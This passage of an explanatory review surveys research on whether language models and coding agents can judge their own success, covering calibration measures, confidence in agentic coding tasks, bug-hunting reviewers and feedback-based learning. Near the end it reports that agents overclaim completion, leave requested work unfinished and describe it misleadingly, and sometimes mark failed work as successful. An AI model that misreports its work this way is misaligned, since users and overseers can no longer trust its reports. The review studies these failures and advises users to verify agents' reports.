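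Comparing models on the same questions is a good way to separate self-knowledge from a shared sense of difficulty. The result fits Cash and Oppenheimer's view that chatbots rely on intrinsic cues. But a single yes or no is a coarse measure, and the models gave it before attempting the task, so the result is better evidence about estimates made before a task than about those made after.

Another of Moran and Whiting's results suggests that models fail to use informative cues in their own writing. They asked GPT-4o 20 times whether it could answer each question in a multi-subject exam. The share of yes answers predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.63. A simple statistical model did about as well using only features of the question, and reached 0.71 when it also used features of GPT-4o's written reasoning, including counts of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck".

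The comparison is not quite fair, because fitting such a statistical model requires examples with known outcomes, which GPT-4o did not get. Still, written hesitation is roughly comparable to a person's feeling that a task is difficult, and a chatbot can reread it. Models that write out their reasoning may therefore have a useful cue that they fail to use.

### What models learn when trained to judge themselves

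Training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but what the model learns may not carry over to new subjects. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, since the models stated a number before training, but afterwards the researchers read the prediction from the models' activations.

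On questions similar to the training material, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On less familiar subjects, it followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one option over the others. Yax and colleagues define this as:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one.

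Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, one of which is correct. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88, so confidence based on consistency will be high and will not reveal the error. This may have happened with Gemini if it consistently mistook the sketches for other things, but the Carnegie Mellon results do not show whether it did. Yax and colleagues' findings also concern small models with special training, so they cannot establish what commercial chatbots based their confidence on in 2024 and 2025.

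### Similar results and different processes

People may also base their confidence on consistency. According to Steyvers and Peters, Koriat later proposed that people feel certain when the possible answers they come up with agree with each other. People and LLMs could therefore share this basis and still differ in what they learn from attempting a task.

Cash and colleagues caution that "similar outcomes do not necessarily imply similar processes". People and chatbots were about equally accurate overall, but they may have reached that accuracy in different ways. On the trivia quiz, for instance, people and chatbots were most overconfident on different questions.

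ChatGPT's estimate rose after the sketch task, but it may still have had some information about how well it had done, because its confidence in individual items separated good guesses from bad ones about as well as people's did. Its error could have come from consistently rating single answers too high, which would be a calibration problem, or from the way it turned those ratings into a total. Only the second would be a failure to review the task as a whole.

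## Later tests with longer tasks and with feedback

The Carnegie Mellon study used short tasks, and neither people nor models learned their results before giving the after-task estimate. In later tests, some researchers had models estimate their chances of success during coding tasks with dozens of steps, and others told models which of their attempts had succeeded.

Most of these researchers report expected calibration error, which measures confidence in single answers or tasks rather than in totals. They group answers into bands by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A value of 0.20 means that confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so a fall in it does not show whether confidence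 rose or fell.

### Short questions without feedback

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, came closest to repeating the Carnegie Mellon comparison. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions in groups of ten. With one prompt, the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right. With another, it only read the questions and estimated how many it could get right.

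The estimates made without answering were generally lower than those made after answering. On a separate set of 100 difficult factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right. It estimated its score at 78% after answering and 25% without answering.

On the science questions, the estimate made without answering was more accurate in 21 of 27 combinations of model, subject and level. Five of the six exceptions were in high-school or college biology, where the models got about nine questions in ten right and had little overconfidence to correct.

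Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, seems to have found the opposite. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions on factual recall, logic and mathematics, and gave their confidence before and after answering each one. Confidence given after answering had a lower expected calibration error in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, and a higher AUROC in 20. The biggest gain was Sonnet's on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

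The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kale does not report average confidence, so the models may have become more or less confident after answering. The models also wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems, which gave them something to inspect, whereas most of Xu and colleagues' questions only required choosing an option. Xu and colleagues also asked for an estimate of a total, which may not improve even when confidence in single answers does.

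### Coding tasks with many steps

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code until it decides that a job is done. It gets some feedback from command output and error messages, but it does not see the final tests that determine whether its solution passes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and stated its chance of success after each one.

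All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they gained experience with a task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In the early steps, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so AUROC rose. Confidence on the failed tasks then kept rising slowly, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Several Sonnet models got better again at separating successes from failures when the researchers had them reconsider the solution they had submitted.

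Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence mostly fell during the work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that requires changes to about four files per task on average. Separate runs of the same model did the coding and made the confidence estimates. Some estimating runs were given only the task and the existing code, others a record of the work so far, and others the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

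| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

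Between the first and last checks during the work, average confidence moved closer to the actual success rate for all three models, and expected calibration error fell. But confidence declined about equally on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's dropped slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). When most attempts fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the estimates don't distinguish failures from successes.

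Claude's average confidence was 17% three-quarters of the way through the work, but 61% for finished patches. Reviewers of finished patches saw the patch but not the record of how the agent had made it, so they couldn't see any false starts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. Consistent with this, AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models, though differences that small could be due to chance.

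The comparison with Barkan and colleagues is also limited because they questioned the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used separate runs to test whether a model can judge an attempt by another copy of itself. This difference could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, but so could the harder tasks, the newer models or the wording of the prompts.

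Confidence can also rise when models argue against an opponent. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate each other in pairs. The models' average confidence in winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over three rounds, although it should have been 50% because only one side can win. When the researchers told models debating copies of themselves that their chance was exactly 50%, average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

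### Asking reviewers to look for bugs

The last two rows of estimates in the table come from reviewers who were given the same patches but different instructions. Ordinary reviewers estimated whether a patch was correct. Others were told to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps first. The search reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but it took about twice as many steps and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 a patch.

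One patch for the website Open Library shows how this can help. The patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the new line matched its neighbors. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data to a later function that would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. According to Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers mostly look for signs that a patch is right and rarely try to prove it wrong.

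For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by 12 points on bad patches and 11 on good ones, and its reviewers became no better at telling the two apart. This is possibly because a reviewer told to find problems can nearly always list some, whether or not they affect the final test results.

Kaddour and colleagues also produced a shift like this without a second review, by correcting GPT's ordinary estimates with a simple formula fitted to known results. This brought expected calibration error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. A low error does not show that the estimates can distinguish good patches from bad ones, since a reviewer that gave every patch 35% would have a calibration error of zero.

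The results for Gemini and Claude are more promising. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. With only 22 successful patches for Gemini and 27 for Claude, neither difference was statistically significant.

### Telling models how they did

A model that can't judge how well an attempt went might still learn from being told the result. Barkan and colleagues tested this with a series of nine contracts. For each contract, a model saw a Python task, estimated its chance of success, and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for working code or lost $1 for faulty code, and was told the result. If it declined, it got no feedback on that task.

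Half the tasks came from a pool that all the models had solved earlier, and half from a pool that none had solved. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting every task would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every task.

GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and declined far more contracts. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose.

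Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by being choosier, without getting better at ranking the tasks. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones. Its average profit per offer is:

0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.40 = $0.15

Feedback therefore improved some models' decisions more than it improved their estimates of their own ability. Every model remained overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even on the ninth contract.

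Barkan and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that they should be more careful in future. Models that lowered their estimates may simply have followed this advice, though GPT-4.1 received it too. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before estimating their chances, and they had no human comparison group. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would have learned faster, or whether models would have done better with time to think.

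Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, gave even more explicit feedback. They had models play a quiz in which a confident wrong answer lost more points than a less confident one, and sent them messages such as "You are currently overconfident". They then placed a summary of the game before new questions.

Under the harsher of two scoring systems, Llama 3.1 70B's expected calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on trivia. On a much harder multiple-choice exam, the error fell only from 0.60 to 0.53, so the model was still extremely overconfident on that exam.

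A longer record of results can help more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stored a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and an outside grade for each. For every new task, their system finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident and calculates the share in which it succeeded. The model also reads the record and restates its confidence, and the system averages the two figures to get its final estimate.

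On AppWorld, a set of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88 and cut its expected calibration error from 0.16 to 0.09. Half of each estimate is a success rate calculated outside the model, so not all of the improvement comes from the model's own judgment.

When Zhang and colleagues let a model grade its own past work, the record was less useful than one without results, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. Using grades from a separate AI judge instead, which was right 91% of the time, kept most of the benefit.

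Developers can also use results in training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for accurate confidence at each step of a task:

reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 30%, the model scores 0.79 on average when it states 30% and 0.43 when it states 90%, so it does best by stating the true probability. Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 in three simulated environments.

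In a further experiment with live attempts, the trained model could often predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, which it would need to do to notice a poor performance.

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have asked the newest models to estimate the same score both before and after a task. Some recent papers report one of the two estimates.

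*Blind Spots* (2026) covers only estimates made before the task, and only for openly available models. All of the models overestimated their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the models' estimates fell less than their success rates did, which is the hard-easy effect again.

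In *AgentTime* (2026), models finished each task and then estimated their overall score, the share of hidden tests that their program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, often estimating about 80% whatever the result. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated scores in the mid-90s when its program had passed fewer than half the tests.

Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This may not reflect progress in self-assessment, because the researchers used a separate message to ask Opus 5 and Sol for their scores, but not in the experiment with the two older models.

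Newer models can report their results very accurately when a task has a clear check. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The models' final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" agreed with an independent grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. The reports were probably this accurate because an agent can run Lean itself and see whether its proof passes. The result would also be weaker evidence of self-knowledge if the models rarely failed, since a model that solves nearly every problem can always report success and rarely be wrong.

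### Deciding whether to trust a model's report

An agent's report of success is about as reliable as the check behind it. If the agent has run a test that shows whether the task succeeded, the user can ask for the output or run the test again. If it has only reread its own work, a stated confidence of 90% adds little, and a lower figure is not necessarily based on better information. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, so the drop would have been a poor reason to stop a job.

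*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work incomplete and commonly gave misleading reports about it. One explanation in the paper is that raters may prefer reports that claim completeness to ones that admit gaps, so training discourages agents from admitting them. On long or tedious jobs, it therefore makes sense to check a few items instead of relying on the agent's summary.

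When no test can settle whether the code is correct, a fresh run of the model with instructions to find bugs is worth trying. The specific faults it lists are more useful than its percentage confidence, because the user can check them. Switching to another company's model does not reliably help. In a small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini's average confidence was 72% in its own patches and 91% in GPT's.

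Someone who regularly gives a model the same kind of work can record its stated confidence and the independently checked results. If jobs it rated at 90% succeeded 60% of the time, 60% is the better estimate for the next job it rates at 90%. These corrected estimates can also help decide what to check first. When Zhang and colleagues set aside the 10% of cases with the lowest corrected confidence, the success rate among the rest was on average 4.8 percentage points higher than among all cases.

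A user's feeling of having checked the work is unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people used a coding agent on tasks with defects that were not obvious. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results from the first round did not measurably improve their calibration in the second. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, since people worked substantially longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect.
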